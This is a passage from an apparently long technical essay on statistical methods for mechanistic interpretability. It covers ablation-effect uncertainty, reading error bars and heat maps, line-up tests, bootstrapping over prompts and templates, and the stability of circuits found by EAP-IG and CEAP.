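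For the invented head with an average effect of 0.08, the analyst might compare a circuit with and without the head. Suppose leaving it out raises the error by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. The analyst can't tell from these data which circuit is better and should report both as possible. Searching through many circuits makes a chance fit more likely. GPT-2 small's 144 heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and some of them will match the model well on 20 prompts by chance.

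Sometimes no amount of data can show which circuit is correct. If two heads can each do the same job alone, a circuit with only the first and a circuit with only the second may reproduce the model equally well. Statisticians call such a problem *non-identifiable*, and Méloux and colleagues think this is the main cause of unreliable findings in interpretability. They make an exception for the average effect of a fully specified ablation, which has a single true value, so an analyst can estimate a weak effect and test it. But the question of whether the mechanism sits in the ablated head may still have no unique answer.

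This is a good reason to report an uncertainty for every ablation effect, but the argument is mostly conceptual. It doesn't show how many of the weak effects in published circuits are false, and Méloux and colleagues call their framework tentative.

### No benchmark to catch mistakes

Most of machine learning can get by with weak statistics because public benchmarks expose its mistakes. If a new method for classifying images doesn't work, it will score poorly on a shared set of images. Interpretability has no comparable score for whether an account of a network's internals is true. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark ranks methods for finding circuits, but a circuit can score well on it and still contain a few heads that contribute nothing. Interpretability researchers therefore have to build their own safeguards, such as a test with a stated null hypothesis.

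In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods, including ablation, to the 6502, a computer chip whose workings are completely known. The methods produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works.

Ablation can mislead even when every measurement is exact. Disabling a transistor that helps add numbers will stop any game that relies on addition, and an experimenter who tried only one game might conclude that the transistor was specific to it. A significance test wouldn't correct this mistake, because the damage is real. The chip study is therefore a better argument for trying methods on systems that researchers already understand than for requiring p-values. Neural networks that researchers already understand are hard to find. Researchers can't be sure which algorithm an ordinarily trained model has learned, and a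 model forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble ordinary models.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus on people who have to rely on a finding, for instance in medical diagnosis. They want shared guidelines for checking experiments, such as running the method on null baselines like random models or scrambled labels. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly correct, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison. Error bars in both papers would not have resolved that disagreement. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

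### How well people judge by eye

The arguments so far assume that informal judgement is unreliable, and psychologists and statisticians have measured how reliable it is for some kinds of plot. Fisher, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial in a massive online open course*, asked 2,039 volunteers from an online data analysis course to judge whether the relationships in scatterplots were significant at the 0.05 level. Each student saw a random set of eight plots from a library in which half had p-values of about 0.024 and half about 0.34, so none was very close to the threshold.

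In the standard plots, which had 100 points, the students correctly called 47.4 percent of the significant relationships significant and wrongly called 25.4 percent of the nonsignificant ones significant. This was better than guessing, but they missed more than half of the relationships that a routine calculation would have detected. Not knowing the definition doesn't seem to be the reason, because about 95 percent of students had answered each of two quiz questions on p-values correctly by their second attempt.

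The students did worst on plots with 200 points, where they called significant and nonsignificant plots significant about equally often. In a larger sample, a weaker relationship is enough to reach the same p-value. A p-value of 0.024 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 with 100 points but only 0.16 with 200, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that the weaker correlation may be too faint to see. An analyst who measures a weak head on many prompts faces a similar problem. With 2,000 prompts, a test would clearly distinguish the invented head's average effect from zero, but a plot of the individual effects would look almost centred on zero.

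The trial measured how well people predict a test's result, which is different from how well they detect real relationships. A relationship with a p-value of 0.024 could be an accident of sampling, so a student who dismissed it might be right that it isn't real.

Error bars help less than one might expect, because many researchers misread them. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine journals to adjust an online figure. The task was to move two averages, drawn with error bars, until the difference between them was just significant at 0.05. Of the 473 who gave usable answers, many misjudged the distance badly. R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012) reports that, on average, respondents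 put the averages too far apart when the bars showed 95 percent confidence intervals (equivalent to p = 0.009) and too close together when they showed standard errors (p = 0.109). For two separate groups of equal size, a difference that is just significant at 0.05 should have confidence intervals that overlap by about a third of their length, or standard error bars with a gap of about one standard error between them.

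Belia and colleagues also found that respondents didn't appreciate the difference between two independent groups and repeated measurements on the same subjects. This matters for ablation because the analyst runs the same prompts through the normal and the ablated model. Suppose the analyst tests the invented head on 200 prompts, and the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.2 across prompts in both models. A bar chart would show averages of 3.00 and 2.92, each with a standard error of 0.085. The error bars overlap by about half their length, and a reader might well conclude that the head does nothing. But some prompts are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and this shared variation cancels when the analyst subtracts one run from the other on each prompt. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.35, so their average of 0.08 has a standard error of 0.025 and is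 more than three standard errors from zero.

One of the rules Cumming and Finch (2005) give for reading such figures, in *Inference by Eye*, is to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest, which for ablation means a bar on the difference. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a simple rule for that case: an average of at least ten measurements is significant at the 0.05 level if it is more than about two standard errors from zero. On the original 20 prompts, the invented head's average is only about one standard error from zero. An analyst who applies this rule is already doing an approximate test, which only requires dividing the average by its standard error.

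### The same effect in two heat maps

Many circuit analysts look at heat maps in which each head is a square and a stronger colour means a larger effect. Plotting software often gives the largest effect in the map the deepest colour, so the colour of a weak head depends on the strongest head shown. If the strongest head has an effect of 1.5, a head with an effect of 0.08 gets about 5 percent of the full colour and is hardly visible. If the analyst leaves out the strong heads and the largest remaining effect is 0.10, the same head gets 80 percent and looks important.

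This kind of scaling also gives every map a square in the deepest colour, even when no head has a real effect. If all 144 heads had an average effect of zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.078, the largest estimate would typically be about 0.22 by chance. An analyst can avoid this by using one fixed scale for all maps, or by colouring each head by its estimated effect divided by its standard error.

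The nearest experimental evidence comes from Fisher and colleagues, who showed students some plots with the axes zoomed out, so that the same points filled less of the picture. This made the students more likely to call a plot significant, whether or not it was. Adding a fitted line had the same effect. Beribisky, Davidson and Cribbie (2019), in *Exploring perceptions of meaningfulness in visual representations of bivariate relationships*, also found that people varied considerably in how strong a relationship had to be before they called it meaningful. Two analysts with the same heat map may therefore set different thresholds for a meaningful effect. They could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum effect before they look.

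None of these experiments tested circuit researchers or used heat maps of ablation effects. People who look at such maps every week may well do better than students looking at unfamiliar scatterplots.

Some evidence suggests that practice helps. After their first attempt, students in the scatterplot trial saw the correct answers and could try again with new plots. Among the 101 who did, the odds of recognising a significant relationship in a standard plot rose about fivefold, and their accuracy on nonsignificant plots did not fall significantly. But with only 35 points per plot, they mostly became more willing to call any relationship significant, and with 200 points there was no significant change. These students chose to try again, so they may have been unusually motivated. Circuit researchers rarely get this kind of feedback, because nobody can tell them afterwards which heads' weak effects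 were real.

Formal results are easy to misread too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, describes a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a professor's 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4. Only about 2 percent rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference* reports that 99 percent of its respondents got at least one statement about p-values wrong. Counting a single mistake as failure is strict, but requiring a test doesn't guarantee that people will draw the right conclusion from it. Still, when an effect and its standard error are published, a reader who understands them can check the conclusion, which is hard to do with someone else's impression of a heat map.

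### Turning looking into a test

Analysts don't have to give up looking in order to test. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, describe a method called the *line-up*, after the police procedure in which a witness tries to pick out a suspect from a row of people. It works as follows:

1. The analyst states a null hypothesis and generates 19 datasets in which it is true, for example by shuffling the real data.
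2. A computer plots all 20 datasets in the same way and puts the real one in a random position.
3. A viewer who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real plot is one of 20 similar plots, so a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct choice therefore has a p-value of 0.05. Several independent viewers can give stronger evidence. The probability that at least two out of five pick the real plot by luck is about 0.02.

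With this method, the viewer can respond to any pattern, because the null plots show how often random data produce something equally striking. This answers the common objection that a test requires the analyst to know in advance what to look for. Buja and colleagues accept that analysts don't need the method when a structure is strong, but recommend it for borderline cases. They also warn against noticing a pattern and then "confirming" it on the same data with a test designed to fit it.

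In *Map Line-ups*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) apply the idea to something close to a heat map. They show six maps of Texas, with darker areas marking more cancer deaths. One map is real, and the other five are simulated so that neighbouring areas are unrelated. They describe picking out the real map as formal statistical evidence that cancer deaths have a spatial pattern. But a single viewer would pick it by luck one time in six, so one correct choice is weak evidence.

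A circuit analyst could build a line-up from ablation effects. If ablating a head had no systematic effect, a drop of 0.3 on a prompt would be about as likely as a rise of 0.3. The analyst could therefore make a null heat map by choosing at random, with equal probability, whether to reverse the signs of all heads' effects on each prompt, then averaging each head's effects across prompts. The analyst would repeat this to make 19 null maps and draw them on the same colour scale as the real one.

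If the maps included the name movers, any colleague would spot the real map at once, which would be no evidence about the weak heads. The analyst would have to remove the strong heads from all 20 maps first. A correct choice would then show that something among the remaining heads was unlikely to be noise, but not which head. The analyst also couldn't be the viewer after seeing the real map, because familiarity alone might make it stand out.

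The line-up is most useful for patterns that nobody specified beforehand, such as a band of weak effects in neighbouring layers. For the average effect of one head, the analyst already knows what to measure and can compute the uncertainty of that average directly from the effects on individual prompts.

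## Bootstrapping: how uncertain the average effect is

The *bootstrap* uses a list of single-prompt effects to estimate how uncertain their average is. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) compares it with an ideal experiment, in which a researcher draws thousands of samples from the population, averages each one, and sees how widely the averages spread. In practice the researcher has only one sample, so they treat it as the population and draw the thousands of new samples from it.

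### The procedure

For the ablation of one head, the steps are:

1. Run the model on each prompt with and without the ablation, and subtract to get one effect per prompt.
2. Draw as many effects from this list as it contains, at random and *with replacement*, so that some effects come up several times and others not at all.
3. Average the effects in this *resample*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
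5. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 averages as the standard error. For a 95 percent interval, sort the averages and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent.

Suppose there were only five prompts, with effects of 0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.3, which average 0.08. One resample might contain 0.5 twice and leave out 0.3, for an average of 0.12. Another might contain −0.3 twice and leave out 0.5, for an average of −0.08. The spread of such averages shows how much the result depends on which prompts were sampled.

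Resampling takes little compute because it redraws stored numbers and needs no new runs of the model. Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 200 resamples were enough for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, so that two people with the same data don't reach different conclusions because of the random draws. Estimating the uncertainty of a whole circuit takes much more compute, because the search for the circuit has to run again on every resample. Extra resamples don't improve the estimate of the head's effect, because the resampled averages cluster around the observed 0.08, wherever the true average lies.

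For the invented head's 20 prompts, the bootstrap gives a standard error of about 0.076, close to the 0.078 from the textbook formula. If the effects have a roughly symmetric distribution, the bootstrap interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.23. The usual *t interval* runs from about −0.08 to 0.24. It extends 2.09 standard errors to each side, which allows for having estimated the standard deviation from only 20 prompts. Both intervals include zero, so these prompts are too few to show whether the head helps. With 2,000 independent prompts and the same average and spread, both methods give an interval from about 0.065 to 0.095.

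For a plain average, the bootstrap adds little to the formula. It is more useful for a quantity whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as the head's effect as a share of the normal logit difference. That share is 0.08/3.0, or 2.7 percent, and both numbers would change with another sample of prompts. The analyst can compute both averages on each resample, divide them, and take the interval from the 10,000 ratios.

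### Keeping the two runs together

The analyst must take the difference between the normal and ablated runs on each sentence before resampling. Hesterberg also describes a bootstrap for two separate groups, using a student's timings of commercials in ten half-hours on basic television channels and ten on channels that cost extra. The half-hours in the two groups aren't paired, so Hesterberg resamples each group separately and then compares the averages. If an analyst did this with normal and ablated runs, each resample would compare the normal model on one set of sentences with the ablated model on another.

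Resampling the two runs separately would lose the precision gained by running both models on the same prompts. If the logit difference again has a standard deviation of 1.2 in each run, the standard error with 20 prompts would be about 1.2 × √(2/20), or 0.38, nearly five times as large as with paired effects. The analyst would need more than 20 times as many prompts to get the same standard error as with pairing.

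In resample ablation, each effect depends on both the prompt and the replacement activation, so the analyst should keep each prompt paired with its replacement when bootstrapping. In mean ablation, all prompts share one average activation, computed from a set of reference sentences. To include the uncertainty of that average, the analyst also has to resample the reference sentences, compute a new mean, and rerun the ablated model each time.

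### What an interval that excludes zero establishes

The interval from 2,000 independent prompts excludes zero. This supports only the first of the four meanings of "significant", that the average effect over prompts is not zero, because the data cover just one head and one kind of ablation.

The same interval can also help to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter, by comparing it with a threshold other than zero. If a circuit may lose up to 0.3 of the logit difference, the interval from the original 20 prompts lies entirely below that limit, since its upper end is 0.24. We can therefore conclude, at the usual level of confidence, that the circuit could do without this one head, even though 20 prompts are too few to determine whether the head helps or harms.

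### A precedent in mediation analysis

Medical and psychological researchers have long bootstrapped a quantity closely related to an ablation effect, the *indirect effect* in *mediation analysis*. This is the part of one variable's influence on another that passes through a third. For instance, *Body image mediates the depressive effects of weight gain in new mothers* estimates how much weight gain affects depressive symptoms through concerns about body image. In the simplest case, the indirect effect is the effect of weight gain on body image multiplied by the effect of body image on symptoms.

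Estimates of a product can be skewed even when the estimates of its two factors are not. Suppose each factor is 0.2 and its estimates typically fall between 0 and 0.4. The true product is 0.04, but multiplying the two highest estimates gives 0.16, which is 0.12 too high, while multiplying the two lowest gives 0, which is only 0.04 too low. Sobel's z-test, an older method, assumes that estimates of the product are normally distributed. *Attentional control mediates the relationship between social anhedonia and social impairment* gives this assumption as a reason to bootstrap instead. The body-image study cites simulations by MacKinnon, Lockwood and Williams in which a bias-corrected bootstrap gave the most accurate confidence limits. This version adjusts the cut-off points when the resampled estimates are off-centre.

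Méloux and colleagues define a component's ablation effect as an indirect effect in this sense, with the component as the mediator. The statistical problem is easier in a neural network because the analyst can set the mediator directly and compute the effect on each prompt exactly, instead of estimating two relationships and multiplying them. The average can still be skewed if a few prompts have very large effects, but the skew shrinks as the analyst adds prompts. The precedent supports bootstrapping, but it doesn't show that ordinary t intervals for average ablation effects are badly wrong.

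### When prompts share a template

All the intervals so far assume the prompts are independent. Sentences from one template share their grammar and most of their words, so a head may well have similar effects on them. Bogdan, an interpretability researcher, argues that analysts can relax most assumptions of common tests, but not independence. Interpretability data are often grouped, with many word positions within one response or many prompts within one type of task. An analyst who treats every measurement as independent will underestimate how much results vary and may get a tiny p-value from random data.

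To show how strong the dependence can be, Bogdan took activations from one layer of a small reasoning model at every position in its responses to 50 exam questions, more than 10,000 positions in all. He trained a simple classifier to tell which of the 50 responses a position came from. It was right more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by chance. He found the figure suspiciously high, but a second kind of classifier still reached 65 percent. The positions therefore contained much less independent information than their number suggests.

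Bogdan's usual remedy is to average within each group and then run a simple test on the averages. In a study of 20 model responses, he and his colleagues tested whether two large tables of numbers for each response were correlated. They computed one correlation per response and found it positive in 18 of the 20. Pooling all the entries would have given more than 100,000 data points, and the pooled test could have been extremely significant even if the correlation had been positive in 11 responses and negative in nine, a split that could easily happen by chance.

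Suppose the 2,000 prompts for the invented head come from ten templates, with 200 prompts each, and the effects of two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. This means that a tenth of the variance in the effects comes from differences between templates. A standard formula gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = prompts / [1 + (prompts per template − 1) × correlation]

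= 2,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 96.

The standard error is then 0.35/√96, or 0.036. The estimate of how much templates differ uses only ten templates, so the t interval has 9 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of templates) and extends 2.26 standard errors to each side. The interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.161, so the 2,000 prompts no longer rule out an average effect of zero.

| Prompts | Standard error | 95 percent t interval |
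|---|---|---|
| 20, independent | 0.078 | −0.08 to 0.24 |
| 2,000, independent | 0.008 | 0.065 to 0.095 |
| 2,000 from 10 templates | 0.036 | −0.001 to 0.161 |
| 2,000 from 100 templates | 0.013 | 0.054 to 0.106 |

The last row shows that the number of templates matters more than the number of prompts. With ten templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100, however many names the analyst puts into them. Raising the total to 20,000 prompts would lower the standard error only from 0.036 to 0.035. Bogdan advises anyone with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 to collect more data, since interpretability data are usually easy to collect. This analyst would have to write new templates, which takes more work than generating prompts.

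Even a correlation of 0.1 is easy to see in a plot of the ten template averages. If templates made no difference, these averages, each over 200 prompts, would have a standard deviation of about 0.025. With this correlation, it would be about 0.11, and two or three of the ten averages would typically be negative. An analyst who saw this might want to find out why the head seems to help in some sentence patterns and not in others.

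### Resampling whole templates

To bootstrap clustered prompts, the analyst draws templates instead of single prompts. Each resample has ten templates drawn with replacement, and each draw includes all 200 of that template's effects. This follows Hesterberg's general rule that researchers should normally resample the way they drew the original data.

The bootstrap works poorly with few templates because its intervals are too narrow in small samples. In the example, it would give a standard error of about 0.034 and an interval from about 0.01 to 0.15. This interval excludes zero, whereas the more trustworthy t interval on the same ten averages just includes it. For ten observations from a normal distribution, Hesterberg calculates that a nominal 95 percent bootstrap interval misses the true value 4.8 percent of the time on each side instead of 2.5 percent. For samples of this size, he corrects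 the problem by cutting off only 0.9 percent of the resampled averages at each end, which in the example widens the interval to match the t interval.

An interval that starts at −0.001 shouldn't lead to a very different conclusion from one that starts at 0.001. The average effect across templates is probably positive, but its size is very uncertain with ten templates.

With three templates, only ten different combinations can be resampled, and one resample in nine consists of a single template three times over. A t interval at least reflects the small sample, since with three templates it extends 4.3 standard errors to each side. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates for the naming task, which is enough for a rough interval but far fewer than their 100,000 sentences might suggest.

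If the conclusion is only about these ten templates, the differences between them aren't a source of sampling error. The right method is then to draw 200 prompts with replacement *within* each template, which again gives an interval of about 0.065 to 0.095. *Method for Evaluating Multiple Mediators* resamples in a similar way in its study of a gene variant, smoking and lung cancer, drawing fixed numbers of patients and healthy controls. Resampling within groups only works if each group is reasonably large. Hesterberg describes a British government survey on welfare fraud with two people in each group, where the bootstrap standard error would have been about 29 percent too small.

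The narrow interval and the wide one can therefore both be correct for the same 2,000 prompts. Most published circuits are meant to explain how a model does a task, rather than how it completes ten sentence patterns, so the wide interval is the relevant one.

### Choosing edges by resampling

Circuit researchers have also used the bootstrap to decide which edges to keep. Nikankin and colleagues built their stability filter for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark competition this way. For each edge, they took the mean and standard deviation of its attribution scores on ten resamples of the training prompts and formed the interval

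mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √10.

They kept an edge only if its whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold (above it for a positive mean, below it for a negative one). They then used the mean as the edge's final score.

The mistaken division by √10 makes this rule far more lenient than it looks, because it shrinks the interval to about 0.6 standard errors on each side. Dividing this way gives what Hesterberg calls the Monte Carlo error, which measures how much the mean of the resamples would change if the computer drew them again. With a threshold of zero, a correct 95 percent interval would let through about 5 percent of edges whose true average is zero. This one would let through more than half of them, and nearly all if it used ten thousand resamples instead of ten.

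In a standard bootstrap, the number of resamples affects only the precision of the calculation, but here it also determines how strict the filter is. Nikankin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 resamples. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5, the circuits' performance score fell from 1.39 to 1.25 to 1.08, and the last is below the 1.24 they got without a filter. Some of the drop may be noise, because the task's validation set is so small. For GPT-2 small on the naming task, the score barely changed.

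The benchmark bases its scores on a formula for faithfulness, which Arad and colleagues give as

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is an average logit difference and the empty circuit has every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. The performance score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out edges that work against the correct answer. A second score measures how far the curve lies from 1, so a circuit that outperforms the full model gains on the first score and loses on the second.

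For the performance score, Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with an optimisation method that chooses all edges together instead of adding them one at a time. On the public test sets, the combination beat the standard greedy method in four of six cases. The largest gain was for Qwen-2.5 on the naming task, from 2.27 to 2.51. The other three gains and both losses were at most 3 percent. The scores come without any measure of uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether such small differences would hold on a new set of test prompts.

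In Nikankin and colleagues' validation results, the filter alone more often moved the circuits' behaviour away from the full model's than towards it, and they left the filter out of the method they chose for the distance score. These results don't support the suggestion by Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition, that removing unstable edges may have made the circuits behave more like the full model. Nikankin and colleagues' results show that resampling can help find edges that improve performance, but they are weak evidence that the filter separates real edges from noise. An edge that fails even a correctly computed filter may still have a small real effect, especially when the training set is small.

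### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap can mislead when there are few prompts, because the sample may look quite unlike the population and the resamples will share that difference. Hesterberg calls the common view of the bootstrap as a method for small samples backward. Suppose a head lowers the logit difference by 1.6 on one sentence in 20 and does nothing on the rest. A sample of 20 prompts has a 36 percent chance of containing no such sentence. Every effect in the sample and every resampled average would then be zero, so the bootstrap would give an average of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

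Skewed effects like these cause trouble in larger samples too. Hesterberg analysed 1,664 telephone repair times, most of them short and a few very long. A 95 percent t interval for their average would fall entirely below the true value about 3.5 percent of the time instead of 2.5. The bootstrap interval from step 5 was somewhat better but still missed too often on that side. A more accurate version, the *bootstrap t*, takes the difference between each resample's average and the observed average and divides it by that resample's standard error. The spread of these ratios, instead of a textbook value such as 2.09, then determines how far the interval extends on each side. The bootstrap t is worth the small extra effort for ablation effects with a few extreme prompts, though it can't make up for a type of prompt that is missing from the sample.

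The bootstrap fails for the largest value in a sample. Suppose an analyst wants to know the most damage that ablating a head can do on any prompt. No resample can contain an effect larger than the largest one observed, and with 20 prompts, about 64 percent of resamples will contain that same value. The estimated maximum will therefore look stable even though a new prompt could exceed it.

Analysts often rank components by the size of their effects, ignoring the sign. If the analyst takes the absolute value of each resampled average, none can be negative, so the interval will almost always exclude zero. For the invented head with 20 prompts, the interval would run from about 0.004 to 0.23, whereas the signed interval runs from −0.07 to 0.23. Taking the absolute value of each prompt's effect before averaging is worse. A head whose effects scatter symmetrically around zero with a standard deviation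 of 0.35 has an average absolute effect of about 0.28, and adding prompts won't bring that average closer to zero. It may be a useful measure of how much the head disturbs the output, but it doesn't show that the head helps. The analyst can avoid this problem by resampling the signed effects and ignoring the sign only when ranking the components.

The bootstrap also can't correct for prompts that don't represent the task. If every sentence in the sample uses common English first names, so does every resample, and the interval doesn't account for the head's effect on rare names. The competition's organisers guarded against part of this problem by keeping a private test set for the naming task, with names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test data. An analyst can similarly hold back some names and templates and measure the head's effect on them separately.

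## How far effects and circuits change when the prompts change

An analyst who judges weak effects by eye assumes that another set of prompts would give similar results. If that is usually true, a formal test adds little. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption in their variance study by repeatedly searching for the same circuits on slightly different prompts.

They used the naming task, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to fit a noun. In greater-than, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should pick a year after 1741. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer model with about a billion parameters) and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions.

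### How much single effects vary

Before building any circuits, Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effect of ablating one edge varies between prompts. Computing exact effects takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would need about 6.5 million runs. They therefore computed exact effects only for the naming task in GPT-2 small, and compared them with the results of *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which is attribution patching applied to edges.

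They measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. For exact effects this ratio was about 0.5, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 typically had a standard deviation of about 0.05. For the EAP estimates the ratio was often above 1.

These ratios describe variation between single prompts, but analysts build circuits from averages over many prompts. With a ratio of 0.5 and 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 0.5/√100, or 5 percent of the average. A ratio of 1 gives 10 percent, which is still small enough to tell the effect from zero without a test. The invented head's standard deviation of 0.35 is 4.4 times its average of 0.08, so 100 prompts would leave a standard error of 44 percent, and the analyst would need about 7,700 prompts to reduce it to 5 percent.

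Whether a published average is reliable therefore depends on the number of prompts and on the ratio for that edge, so wide variation between prompts doesn't by itself show that the average is unreliable. The ratio will be large for almost any edge whose average is close to zero.

### How much circuits overlap

To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues use the *Jaccard index*:

Jaccard index = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in at least one of them.

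The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. For partly overlapping circuits of equal size, it is lower than the fraction of edges they share. Two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges contain 12 different edges in total, so their index is 8/12, or 0.67. To reach 0.8, two circuits of equal size have to share about 89 percent of their edges.

The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and ran the whole search on each. They used EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The average index between pairs of circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The researchers tentatively propose 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit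 and recommend reporting the index routinely.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, naming | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Llama, naming | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Llama-Instruct, naming | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
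| Llama-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Under the bootstrap, only the agreement task in GPT-2 small meets the threshold, and its circuit on the original data is a single edge. Excluding this case lowers the bootstrap average to 0.50. Most of the other circuits are also small. For the naming task, the search on the original data found 20 edges in GPT-2 small and seven in each Llama model. Replacing just one of seven edges lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the threshold.

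Some of these circuits also explain little of the model's behavior. Méloux and colleagues define *circuit error* as the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. For Llama-3.2-1B under the bootstrap, the error was 0.66 on the naming task and 0.80 on agreement. Few analysts would publish a circuit that disagrees with the model on two prompts out of three, so the instability of such circuits is weak evidence about published ones. The naming circuits in GPT-2 small are a fairer test, with an error of 0.11 and an index of 0.67.

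An index of that size can occur even when every strong edge turns up every time. Suppose the search selects ten strong edges on any sample, while 20 more lie so close to the cutoff that each has an even chance of being selected. Each circuit then has about 20 edges. Two circuits will share the ten strong edges and about five of the borderline ones, out of about 25 edges that appear in either, so the index is about 0.6. Even small sampling errors can cause this. If the cutoff is 0.100 and an edge has a true effect of 0.102 with a standard error of 5 percent, its measured average will fall below the cutoff about a third of the time.

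The circuit errors fit this explanation. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits had an average overlap of only 0.42, but their errors stayed close to 0.21 (standard deviation 0.02). The edges that differed between circuits made little difference to the answers, either because they were weak or because other edges could have the same effect. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied both the search method and the data. The 330 resulting circuits used 464 different edges, of which 94 appeared in at least 30 percent of the circuits and only four in more than 80 percent.

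Borderline edges may not explain all of the variation between circuits. The overlaps in GPT-2 small seem to cluster around several values, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that the search may settle on a few distinct, stable circuits. The average overlap of 0.67 would then combine pairs of nearly identical circuits with pairs that differ a lot, and using more prompts might not make the circuits more alike.

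### Why new data gave more agreement than resampled data

The bootstrap produced the least agreement, which is odd because its circuits all come from one dataset and so should, if anything, agree more. An edge that looks strong in that dataset by luck will also look strong in most of the resamples. Because some prompts repeat, a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct prompts in the original data, but this doesn't explain the low overlap. The repeats make averages from bootstrap samples vary about as much as averages from fresh datasets of the same size.

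The new datasets therefore probably differed from the original in some other way. They may have been larger, which would make their averages more precise, but Méloux and colleagues don't report how many prompts either kind contained. The circuit errors suggest that the prompts or the circuit sizes differed too. For Llama-3.2-1B on the naming task, the error was 0.65 on the original data, 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on new datasets, so resampling didn't cause the high bootstrap error.

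The paraphrase average isn't directly comparable either, because it leaves out the agreement task, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Across the five combinations of model and task tested with all three procedures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues take the low bootstrap figure as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample. But an analyst usually wants to know whether a colleague with new prompts would find the same circuit, and the 0.790 figure is a better measure of that. At 0.790, two circuits of equal size would share about 88 percent of their edges. That is enough overlap to trust a circuit's main edges, but a weak edge could easily be among the other 12 percent.

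### An estimator with less noise

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, accept that EAP-IG finds different circuits on different samples, but attribute part of the problem to how it scores edges. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the gradient over all the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's activation. The resulting score is inaccurate when most of the change happens where the gradient is small. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based EAP), multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adds the products.

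Suppose, in an example based on their proof, that the path has three equal stretches. Over these stretches, an edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1, respectively. The edge's true contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, and CEAP gives exactly that. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2/3 by the total rise of 5/3 and gets 1.11. EAP-IG would therefore wrongly rank this edge above one with a constant gradient and a true contribution of 1.00.

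Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on the same three tasks, using GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. For each task they took about 10,000 prompts, drew four subsets of 1,000, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. They present the results as curves over a range of circuit sizes and give no overall figure for the improvement.

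The result is evidence that some of the instability comes from the estimator. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that gradient estimates vary more, relative to their mean, than exact effects do. However, CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's. A better estimator also can't remove the sampling error in the true effects, so an edge near the cutoff can still drop out of the circuit on a new sample.

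### Terrible scores on single prompts

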